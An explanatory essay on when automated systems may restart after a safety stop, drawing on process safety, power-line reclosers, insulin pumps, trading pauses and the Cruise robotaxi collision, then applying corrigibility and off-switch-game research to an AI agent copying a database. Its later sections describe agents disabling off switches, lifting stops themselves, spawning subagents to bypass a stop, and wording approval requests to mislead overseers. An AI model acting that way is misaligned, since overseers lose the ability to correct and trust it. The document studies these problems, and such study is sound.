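IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires that once the safety system has put a process into a safe state, the process stays there until someone resets it, unless the plant's written safety requirements provide otherwise. Engineers who want an automatic reset must therefore justify it in advance for that particular hazard.

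Burner controls can allow a little more automation. When the flame in a boiler or furnace goes out, the controller closes the fuel valves, and a fan blows fresh air through the combustion chamber to remove unburned gas. Depending on the equipment and applicable rules, the controller may then try to relight the burner a few times or not at all. If the flame doesn't return within the allowed number of attempts, the controller goes into *lockout*, which ends automatic restarts and requires a person to intervene.

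The limit is meant to prevent an explosion. Natural gas can ignite when it makes up about 5–15% of the air. Suppose a burner releases 28 litres of gas per second into a 10-cubic-metre chamber, and the controller keeps the valve open for five seconds per attempt. One failed attempt leaves 0.14 cubic metres of gas, or 1.4% of the chamber. If no gas escapes, three attempts bring the level to 4.2% and a fourth to 5.6%. The next spark could then ignite the whole chamber. Gas mixes unevenly, so part of the chamber could become explosive sooner.

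Purging between attempts prevents this build-up. If the incoming air mixes perfectly, blowing in $n$ chamber volumes leaves a fraction $e^{-n}$ of the gas. Four volumes leave 1.8% of the gas, which would reduce a concentration of 5.6% to 0.1%.

It may be unsafe for a controller to keep trying forever, even if it purges every time, because the purge can fail. A damper may be stuck, for example, or a fuel valve may leak after it should have closed. After repeated failures to light, a persistent fault is also more likely, just as another crash was far more likely after a first processor crash in the PC data. Lockout requires a person to look for the fault before the burner releases any more gas.

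A stop can also create a new hazard, as happened at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, on 25 September 1998. Pumps that circulated warm oil shut down, and operators couldn't restart them for hours. Without the oil, a heat exchanger that normally ran hot cooled to far below freezing, and its steel became brittle. When operators restored the flow of warm oil, the exchanger cracked. The escaping gas ignited, killing two workers and injuring eight.

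*The Esso Longford Gas Plant Accident*, the 1999 report of a royal commission set up by the state of Victoria, concluded that Esso had not given its workers the knowledge they needed to deal with the situation. Being able to run the pumps again did not show what condition the exchanger was in. A database copy can have a milder version of this problem. If customers keep editing the old database during an overnight pause, some of the 39 good batches will be out of date by morning. The agent then shouldn't simply continue with batch 41, even if the connection is working perfectly.

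### Which of these conditions apply to software?

The Machinery Regulation covers equipment with moving parts and excludes most IT equipment, so it applies to an industrial robot but not to an agent that copies a database. Its rules for AI in machines are still changing. Ståhl and Romani (2026) report in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add safeguards that previously came directly from the EU AI Act.

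Still, the separation between reset and restart works well for software. After a reset, the database agent could read both databases and run checks, but it would not write anything until it received a separate command to copy batch 41. A single "Continue" button that lifts the stop and resumes the work would skip this stage. The rule about lost connections is useful too. An agent that comes back online should discard old commands or check that they still make sense, since someone may have issued them before the problem appeared.

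The conditions for an automatic restart depend largely on whether the monitor observes the cause of the stop. A robot that halts for a person can resume because the hazard is the person's presence, which its sensors measure directly. But a worker may press an emergency stop button because of something no sensor can detect, such as a strange smell.

This condition applies to software with little change. Suppose an agent pauses because a disk is nearly full, and an administrator frees half of it. The agent has a good case for resuming, because the measurement that triggered the pause has improved and it measures the hazard itself. The checksum program, by contrast, measures only a symptom.

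Exposure to a hazard is harder to define for software than for a machine. Designers can fence off the danger zone around a machine, but corrupted records can spread. A billing program might start reading from the new database during the pause, just as a worker might slip in behind a light curtain while a machine is stopped. Before a restart, someone would have to find out which people and programs use the data. A person who relies on the agent's own summary is like someone who presses reset without a view of the danger zone. However, access controls can keep every other program out of a test table, which may be easier than keeping every worker out of a factory cell.

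The severity criterion in machine safety can apply to AI agents if it is based on whether an action can be reversed instead of on injury. Hauke and colleagues describe a chart that engineers use to decide how reliable a safety function must be. Engineers consider whether an injury would be slight and normally reversible or serious and normally irreversible, how often or how long people are in danger, and whether they could avoid the harm. In their example, a paper-cutting guillotine gets the worst rating on all three, so its safety functions need the highest level of reliability, with fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

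A bad row in a new database table that nobody uses yet is easy to delete, but erasing the old database after a faulty copy could be irreversible unless the company has a good backup. The same agent might write the row and erase the old database within an hour, whereas the guillotine can cause the same injury on every cut. Whether an agent may restart should therefore depend on what it will do next as well as on why it stopped. Customers also have less chance to avoid the harm than a worker who sees a slow machine coming, because they may not learn that their address is wrong until a parcel goes missing.

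The requirement for a working safeguard may be the most useful for software. A checksum program that compares no rows should block the restart, just as a broken protective device must. The Machinery Regulation also prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine generates while learning. For an agent, the equivalent is to deny it write access to its monitor.

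The failure rates are less useful for software. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or sensor will fail from data about its components, but a programming error recurs whenever the same conditions do, rather than at random. Hauke and colleagues note that the machine control standard requires additional measures against such systematic failures. If the checksum program ignores everything after the first 200 characters of an address, it will miss every error beyond that point, even if it has run for ten years without a crash.

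## Which systems restart by themselves, and how well does it work?

Automatic restart has a good record on power lines and in insulin pumps, but the evidence from stock exchanges is mixed. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car that moved again by itself after a collision made a pedestrian's injuries much worse. All of these systems can restart without the manual reset that many factory machines require.

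### Power lines

A wind-blown branch that touches an overhead power line can cause a fault, in which current flows to the ground or to another wire. A fault can start a fire or kill someone nearby. A *recloser* is a switch that cuts the current when it detects a fault, waits a few seconds and turns the current back on. The power stays on if the branch has fallen away, but if the fault is still there, the recloser cuts the current again. A common setting allows three attempts to restore power. After the fourth cut, the recloser locks out, which means the power stays off until a crew comes.

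A recloser tests whether a fault has cleared by turning the current back on, without checking the line first. This usually succeeds because most faults are brief. In *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems*, Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues (2023) cite studies in which as many as 90% of faults cleared within three attempts, but they warn that even the newest of these studies is decades old. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, estimates on its page *Recloser* that 60–80% of faults on overhead lines are temporary. The trade magazine T&D World reports a consensus of 50–70%.

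Even if 80% of faults are temporary, after each failed attempt to restore power the next is less likely to succeed. As a made-up example, suppose that out of 100 faults, the first attempt restores power after 60, the second after another 15 and the third after another 5.

| Before attempt | Faults not yet cleared | Permanent faults among them | Share permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
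| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

A fault is probably temporary at first, but if two attempts to restore power have failed, it is probably permanent. A fourth attempt would achieve nothing and would do some damage, because each failed attempt sends fault current through all the equipment between the power source and the fault.

The lockout mechanism can break too. Wischkaemper and colleagues, who have recorded the current on power lines for decades, found twelve cases in which a recloser kept switching dozens or hundreds of times. One operated about 740 times in a single episode and 320 times in another six months later, and a second recloser operated 1,100 times. The researchers suspect a mechanical failure in older hydraulic models, which usually can't report their activity. In most of the cases, the company that owned the line didn't know about the problem.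 The failure is rare, with twelve cases in 2,500 years of combined monitoring, or about one every 200 years, but a limit on attempts offers little protection against it if only the failed device counts them.

Utilities turn reclosing off in fire weather because each attempt to restore power while a fault remains can throw sparks into dry grass. On hot, dry, windy days, some companies switch to settings that cut the current with no deliberate delay and leave it off. Some of them credit these settings with preventing wildfires. However, outages last longer because a crew may have to inspect the whole dead section before anyone restores power, which can take hours.

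Sometimes the crew finds nothing, and the company must either restore power without knowing the cause or search again. Wischkaemper and colleagues describe a failing cable fitting that produced 79 short bursts of current over six and a half months, all of which ended by themselves. Three of them came while the fire-weather settings were on, and each time 1,900 customers lost power. In the burst that the researchers examined closely, the current had returned to normal about a thirtieth of a second before the recloser opened. Either choice could be a mistake in this case, because the wait was unnecessary for that burst but the fitting really was failing.

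### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, which lowers blood glucose. An insulin pump delivers a small continuous flow, called basal insulin, and larger doses at meals. Too much insulin can push glucose low enough to cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness, and a sleeping person may not notice. Some pumps therefore use a glucose sensor and suspend the basal flow when glucose is low or is predicted to be low soon. Suspending the flow based on a prediction is called *predictive low-glucose suspension*.

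One such system is Basal-IQ, from the pump maker Tandem. It suspends insulin if glucose is at or below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or if it predicts that glucose will fall below about 80 within 30 minutes, according to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an expert position statement. It can restart insulin once glucose starts to rise, according to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*, so it needn't wait for a normal reading. This condition is much easier to meet than a long quiet period, but insulin takes time to act, and glucose could easily rise too high if the pump waited for a normal reading.

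Other pumps restart after a set time. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes an earlier Medtronic design that suspends insulin for up to two hours if the wearer doesn't respond to its alarm, then resumes at the programmed rate. It resumes because stopping insulin is also dangerous, since someone who goes too long without it can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The design therefore limits how long the pump stays stopped, and a pump may restart many times in a week.

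The PROLOG trial, which Forlenza and colleagues published in 2018, tested Basal-IQ in people's homes. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, used a pump and a sensor for three weeks with automatic suspension and three weeks without it, in random order. Median time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with suspension (about 37 minutes a day) and 3.2% without it (about 46 minutes). Average glucose and time above 180 mg/dL were similar in both periods, so the trial found no sign that restarting too late caused a rebound.

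Nine minutes a day is a modest gain, but the wider evidence also suggests a benefit. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a 2023 review, found 11 studies of automatic suspension with 1,130 participants, ten of them randomized trials. Device makers funded five of the studies and supported another three in kind, which is a reason for some caution. An earlier review, *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, concluded that Medtronic's version reduced low glucose but slightly increased high glucose.

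*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, a small study from 2021, looked at individual restarts after 52 insulin suspensions in ten people. The researchers left out suspensions in which people ate sugar, so these 52 are the ones that went well. They lasted 41 minutes on average, and none led to low glucose. In the 35 that lasted at least 20 minutes and had a clear turning point, glucose then rose by an average of only about 23 mg/dL.

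Another known failure occurs when a wearer who feels low eats something sweet while the pump is still withholding insulin, and the two corrections together push glucose too high. The position statement on pregnancy calls this "double treatment" and advises women who have eaten sugar to restart the basal insulin themselves once their glucose is normal. It also says that the pump's settings need changing if suspensions keep happening at the same time of day. Otherwise, the pump can keep responding to the same low every night while no one corrects the dose that causes it.

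Exercise is another weak point. *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy* compared people's lowest glucose readings with predictive suspension on and off. After an extra dose of insulin, the lowest reading averaged 67 mg/dL with it on and 60 with it off. After moderate exercise, the averages were 63 and 61, a difference that could easily be chance. Stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin already in the body, so it can't quickly reverse a fall in blood sugar that has begun.

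### Stock exchanges

On 6 May 2010, many US shares lost much of their value within minutes and then returned to roughly their earlier prices. In response, the SEC, the US market regulator, worked with the exchanges to first introduce automatic trading pauses in single stocks. A system called *limit up-limit down* later replaced those pauses.

The Limit Up/Down mechanism prohibits trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the past five minutes, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. With a 5% band, a stock that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, so a brief fault can pass without halting trading. Moise (2023) explains that the 15-second wait is meant for momentary gaps in the supply of orders, and the five-minute pause for price changes that have a real cause.

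The stock's main exchange then reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. If no such price falls within set limits, the pause may continue beyond five minutes, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The price doesn't have to recover first, so a restart can be successful even if the stock reopens at $70 because the company has just announced a disastrous loss.

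A separate rule halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. According to Clearpool's *Observations after a halt*, the two lower levels don't apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. The 20% level resembles a lockout, except that the market reopens on the next trading day.

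The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of them. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these market-wide halts, concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It may be right, but nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts.

Pauses in single stocks are common enough to allow better comparisons, but two studies disagree about what happens after trading resumes. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* compared pauses on the Nasdaq exchange with similar extreme price moves from before the rules existed. With the pauses, traders submitted more orders and prices became more informative, even during the pause, but after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada found that pauses in Tokyo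 reduced later swings and narrowed the gap.

The Tokyo study has the better method. Pauses happen on volatile days, so a simple comparison can make the pause look like the cause of the volatility. In Tokyo, a pause begins when the price moves by a fixed number of yen, which is a larger percentage for a cheap stock than for an expensive one. Similar percentage moves therefore trigger a pause in some stocks and not in others, largely by accident. Kasahara and Yamada also find that some traders place orders against the move during a pause, which pulls the reopening price back. But Tokyo's rules differ from those in the US, so the result may not apply there.

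Reopening can also fail repeatedly. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, because many of them reopened and soon hit the limit of their allowed price range again. Single stocks have no equivalent of lockout, which would stop automatic reopening after repeated failures.

Other failures came from the data used to trigger pauses. On 9 March 2020, the market-wide halt began 4 minutes and 13 seconds after the market opened, according to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* by the exchange IEX. The index relied on the latest trade in each stock, and many stocks hadn't traded yet that morning. IEX calculates that up-to-date values would have triggered the halt one second after the open. Data problems probably also caused a large share of the pauses in single stocks to be false alarms. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10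 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that these pauses fell by more than 75% after a change in how the system set the first reference price of the day.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that analysis with other evidence.

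| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves again, to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software notices that the wheels are turning unequally and begins a stop |
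| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

In the second movement, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some types of collision and to pull over, out of the way of traffic, after others. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before it, when the car's laser sensors could detect little of the woman except a raised leg. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but a map error caused the software to rule out that position.

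The stop lasted a twentieth of a second and did not affect the decision. A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software neither identified nor tracked them. The wheel readings triggered the final stop, and the software still hadn't recognized that someone was under the car. Without that final stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something it can't identify should wait briefly for remote help. He suspects that Cruise's design was partly a response to public anger about earlier taxis that had stopped and blocked streets. If so, pressure to avoid needless waits contributed to a premature resumption. Exponent points out that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would have investigated before driving on.

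Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and released an update that would have kept the car still. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the flaw could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so a test of that length would probably have missed the problem.

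Cruise didn't survive as a taxi business. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the company had failed to disclose the dragging, and Cruise then halted its driverless cars everywhere. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024, prosecutors announced that Cruise had admitted leaving the dragging out of a report to federal regulators (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions in return for a deferred prosecution. A month later, General Motors stopped funding the taxis, citing growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take (ABC News, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*).

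European Union law sets conditions for restarting driverless vehicles. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, a vehicle that has been in an accident must not resume normal operation until self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is in a safe state. After any safety stop, it may leave its position only once it has been confirmed in the same way that the cause is gone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking but did not change these conditions.

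These rules might not have kept the Cruise car still. They restrict the return to *normal operation*, but the car was pulling over, the kind of safety manoeuvre the same regulation requires a vehicle to attempt after an accident. They also allow a vehicle to check itself without a human operator, and the car's software had not detected anyone underneath.

California took a different approach in April 2026, when its DMV announced standards for remote staff and required companies to report how often their vehicles become immobilized (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Those reports could help show how often driverless cars wait too long, an error otherwise easy to overlook because it rarely injures anyone.

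### Do brief faults and cheap failures explain the results?

A plausible rule is that automatic restart works where most faults are brief, attempts are few and a failed attempt costs little. Part of this follows from arithmetic. Let $q$ be the chance that the hazard is still present, $H$ the harm from restarting into it, and $B$ the benefit of restarting at once if it has gone. Restarting beats waiting for a person when

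$$(1-q)B > qH, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-q}{q}$$

This assumes that the person would find the hazard, which the crews who searched for the failing cable fitting did not.

In the made-up recloser example, $q$ is 20% before the first attempt, so restarting makes sense if the harm from a failure is less than four times the benefit of a success. Before the third attempt, $q$ is 80%, and the harm must be less than a quarter of the benefit. On a wet day, a failure causes some wear on equipment, and a success spares hundreds of homes an outage. With the same line and recloser on a dry, windy day, a failure could burn down a town, so even the first attempt isn't worth making.

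| System | Does the problem usually pass? | Limit | Cost of a failed restart | Cost of staying stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recloser | Yes, for 50–90% of faults | Often three attempts | Wear, or a fire in dry weather | An outage |
| Insulin pump | Yes, but often because insulin is off | On the length of the stop | Another low and another suspension | High glucose, then ketoacidosis |
| Trading pause | Sometimes; the price may have changed for good | None for single stocks | Trades at bad prices and another pause | Nobody can trade |
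| Cruise car | Not for a person trapped underneath | One manoeuvre | Severe injury | Blocked traffic |

The Cruise collision fits the rule, since the restart failed where failure did serious harm. It also shows how someone could misapply the rule by considering the average harm from a failed restart instead of the risk in the particular collision. The average may have looked low, because many collisions are minor and pulling over after them is sensible. But this car had already hit something that it couldn't identify.

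Insulin pumps depart from the rule most. They restart repeatedly with no lockout, and the underlying problem often persists. If the basal dose is too high, glucose recovers only because the pump has stopped, just as the overheated network switch cools only while the database agent is idle. Yet of the four systems, pumps have the best evidence that restarting automatically works. Trading pauses also depart from the rule, but it is less clear that they work.

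Insulin pumps don't need a limit on restarts because the sensor keeps measuring glucose after each one, and the pump can usually suspend insulin again before a new fall becomes dangerous. A long suspension is also harmful, so a lockout that left someone asleep without insulin could be worse than another episode of low blood sugar. Limiting restarts matters most when each failed attempt does damage that stopping again can't undo.

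In the earlier example, batch 40 had a 1.6% chance of a remaining hazard if the second reading was sound and an 11.6% chance if stopping had hidden the symptom. By the same formula, the agent should resume in the first case if the harm from a corrupted batch would be less than about 61 times the benefit of restarting immediately. In the second case, the limit is about 8 times. Copying the data into a test table would reduce the harm enough to meet either limit. The agent could then restart as freely as a pump does, provided the checksum program checks every batch before any other program uses the data.

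## Who may lift a stop?

Even when restarting is worth the risk, the decision may not be the agent's to make. If a person or an outside monitor stopped the agent, whoever is responsible for that stop should decide how it ends, either at the time or through a rule written beforehand. An agent that chose to pause during work it was free to do usually needs nobody's permission to continue. Theoretical work on switching off AI systems supports most of this, but both that work and the rules that lawmakers and AI developers have published deal mainly with the stop itself.

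### The argument from authority

The argument for requiring a person to lift a stop starts from the reason for having stops, which is that the agent may be wrong about whether it is safe to continue. An agent that lifted its own stop would be relying on that same judgment, so its judgment can't be enough to end the stop.

Suppose the company's security team halts the database copy at batch 40 because the agent has been explaining away small mismatches since batch 30. The checks then pass, and the agent concludes that the connection has recovered. It may be right, but the team stopped it because they doubted this kind of conclusion. If the agent's conclusion were enough to lift the stop, the agent could resume whenever it disagreed with the team.

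The argument is much weaker when nobody doubted the agent's judgment. After a stop for a nearly full disk, for example, measuring the free space is enough, and the argument gives no reason to call a person.

People can use their authority in advance, so the argument also doesn't show that a person must be present at the restart. An engineer who sets a recloser to three attempts has already decided that it may turn the power back on. The company could write a rule that the copy may resume once per night if 10,000 known rows arrive intact in a full-speed test. An agent that resumed under this rule would be carrying out the company's decision, whereas a rule such as "resume when it is safe" would leave the whole judgment to the agent.

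### When the agent stops by its own choice

A good reply to the argument from authority is that when an agent stops by its own choice, within its mandate, nobody has forbidden it to continue. The company asked for 100 batches. If the agent halts before batch 41 to read a log and then carries on, it is still doing what the company asked. Similarly, a driver who pulls over because of a rattle may drive on once she is satisfied that the car is fine, though she could not make that decision herself if the police had pulled her over.

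There are also practical reasons not to require a person's release for every voluntary pause. Under such a rule, an agent that paused would lose the permission to continue that it had a minute earlier, and developers who score agents on finished work could end up training them to pause less. People would also have to approve many harmless restarts, since an agent like Claude Code often stops only to collect test results.

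But if the company told the agent to stop when the checks fail, the company imposed the stop, even if it looks voluntary because the agent carried it out. Whether the agent may resume on its own then depends on the wording of the instruction. "Don't copy while the checks are failing" permits the agent to continue once they pass. "Stop if the checks fail" leaves open how the stop ends, and the safer reading is that the agent should ask before resuming.

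The agent may also find something outside its mandate. Suppose a builder opens a wall to run a cable and finds asbestos. Nobody has ordered the builder to stop, but the owner's permission to run the cable didn't cover asbestos, and it still doesn't after the dust clears. Similarly, the company assumed the connection worked when it gave the agent its instruction. If the company would want to know about unexplained mismatches before the agent copied any more, the original instruction doesn't clearly cover batch 41.

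The reply determines whether the agent may restart in the ordinary case, but not whether restarting is wise. An agent with permission can still face an 11.6% chance that the fault remains.

Under this distinction, the stop at batch 40 belongs to whoever set up the checksum program if that program blocks the next batch, but to the agent if the program only logs the mismatch. Yet the danger to the customer records is the same either way, and a programmer may have chosen between the two designs without much thought. The company should therefore decide who controls the restart for each kind of alarm, rather than leave it to the program's design.

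### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They explain that, by default, a rational agent has a reason to resist such interventions. For example, an agent whose goal is to copy a database can't do so if someone switches the agent off.

They analyzed a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026) restates their requirements as a list of five, which amount to this:

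- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
- Any new agents or subsystems that it creates behave the same way.
- As long as nobody presses the button, it does its normal job.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together. Suppose finishing the copy is worth 100 to the agent, being shut down is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button. Disabling the button is worth 10 to the agent. A designer could make shutdown worth 100 too, so that the agent gains nothing by disabling the button. But the agent would then lose nothing if the button broke, so it would have no reason to repair it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best result of this approach as an agent that is indifferent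 between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Soares and colleagues reported that no proposal had yet met all of their requirements.

Read literally, the five requirements don't rule out an agent that shuts down at once and starts again a minute later. The broader definition rules this out, because an agent that undoes a corrective stop isn't cooperating with it. The requirement about new agents also fits restarts well. An agent that may not copy batch 41 shouldn't be able to start a second agent that copies it.

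An agent that asks for permission to resume can influence the answer. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They define a formal variant, *shutdown instructability*, and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. At batch 40, an agent could write "All checks now pass. Continue?" and leave out that nobody knows why they failed. The message would be true, but the person who approved it would not have made an informed decision.

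### What an agent learns from interruptions

An agent that obeys every stop may still learn to avoid being stopped. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a condition called *safe interruptibility* to address this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Roughly, interruptions during training must not change the behaviour the agent eventually learns. If the interruptions ended, the agent should perform as well as if it had never been interrupted.

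Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target. If the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

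where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including one that a person forces on it.

Suppose an agent first picks a network connection, for which it gets no reward, and then copies some data. Copying earns 10 on the fast connection and 6 on the slow one, halting earns 0, and later rewards count in full. Staff are testing the fast network and halt half the jobs that use it. Q-learning gives the fast connection a value of 10, because the best next action there is to copy. Standard Sarsa averages the rewards from finished and halted jobs and gives it a value of 5. The Sarsa agent therefore learns to choose the slow connection, where nobody interrupts it.

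A modified version of Sarsa fixes this by computing its target from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption, which brings the value it learns for the fast connection back to 10. People still can't interrupt too often. If staff halted every job on the fast connection, even a Q-learning agent would never learn that copying there earns 10. The problem is also harder when several agents learn together, because each can learn the pattern of interruptions from changes in how the others behave.

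Safe interruptibility keeps stops from distorting training, but it doesn't establish when an agent should restart. The Q-learning agent goes straight back to the fast connection after every halt, which is fine if staff were only running tests but dangerous if they halted the jobs because the connection was corrupting data. An agent deciding whether to resume needs to consider the reason for the stop.

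### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a stop as information. In their game, a robot has a plan and three options: carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell a person about the plan and wait for them to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure how good its plan is.

Let $U$ be the plan's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of $E[U]$, so the best that the robot can do without asking is $\max(E[U],0)$. A rational person who knows $U$ would allow the plan when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative. Asking is therefore worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, and

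$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$$

The person can allow the good plans and stop the bad ones, but a robot that doesn't ask has to make the same choice for both.

Suppose copying batch 41 is worth 10 if the connection is sound and −50 if it isn't, and the chance of a fault is 10%. Resuming at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and staying stopped is worth 0. A person who knows whether the connection is sound would approve only the safe restarts, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking is worth 5 more than resuming at once, which is the expected loss the person prevents.

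The result holds even if the robot is quite confident in its plan, as long as it has some doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the value-of-information theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. They prove that the robot has no incentive to disable its off switch if the person is rational, and a positive incentive to keep the switch working if $U$ might be either positive or negative.

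But in the game the person knows $U$. At minute eleven, an employee who looks only at the checksum program sees the same passing checks as the agent. If she approves because they pass, she will approve the faulty cases too, so asking her is worth 4, the same as not asking. She adds value only if she learns something the agent doesn't know, perhaps by testing the switch at full speed or by phoning the network team.

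### When asking a person makes things worse

People make mistakes and take time to answer. The original game has no penalty for waiting, but one is easy to add. The table compares different decision-makers, using the same values for batch 41. "Wrong 20% of the time" means the person blocks 20% of the safe restarts and approves 20% of the faulty ones.

| Who decides | Value if the answer is immediate | Value if waiting costs 3 |
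|---|---|---|
| The agent, without asking | 4.0 | 4.0 (it doesn't wait) |
| A person who is always right | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| A person who is wrong 20% of the time | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| A person who is wrong 40% of the time | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| A person who approves everything | 4.0 | 1.0 |

If a person answers immediately, asking them is better than the agent resuming on its own as long as they are wrong less than about 36% of the time. If waiting carries a penalty of 3, that limit falls to about 14%. If the penalty is more than 5, resuming without asking is better even when the person is never wrong.

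Larger stakes can make staying stopped better than asking. If a faulty restart is worth −500, resuming without asking is worth −41. Asking the person who is wrong 20% of the time is worth −2.8, because she approves a fifth of the faulty restarts. Staying stopped is worth 0, so it is the best choice until someone more reliable can look.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of human error, in which people are wrong mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows the plan is

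$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 10$, the person would approve 73% of the safe restarts in the original example and only 0.7% of the faulty ones, and asking would be worth about 6.5. Nearly all of this person's errors are needless waits. A tired employee who approves everything makes the opposite error, so how well approval works depends a great deal on which mistakes real people make.

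If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of asking over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done. So asking helps most when the robot is very unsure and the person can tell good plans from bad ones, and least when the robot already has a strong expectation and the person often overrules it for no good reason. In the paper's example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

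An agent can also put itself in the car's position by mistake, because the error that makes resuming dangerous can also make asking seem unnecessary. Suppose it takes the passing checks as proof that the connection is sound. It then calculates that resuming is worth 10 and that asking the person, who is wrong 20% of the time, is worth 8, so it sees no reason to ask. But with the true 10% chance of a fault, resuming is worth 4 and asking is worth 6.2, so it should have asked.

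Later papers have extended the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the person as a rational player whose preferences are partly random, which makes it possible to calculate the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's preferences with a machine learning model. The robot never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on models that don't account for uncertainty.

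However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies defers more but achieves less, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making an agent doubt everything.

"The Off-Switch Game" also notes that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. If there were another source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. The database agent has another source, because it can run a test copy into an isolated table. The test is harmless and may be more informative than asking a sleepy employee, but if somebody has stopped the agent, it should run the test only if the stop allows it.

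The game also covers only one decision. A migration with faults at batches 40, 55 and 70 needs three decisions, and by the third the employee may be approving out of habit. The 2025 paper leaves such repeated exchanges for future work.

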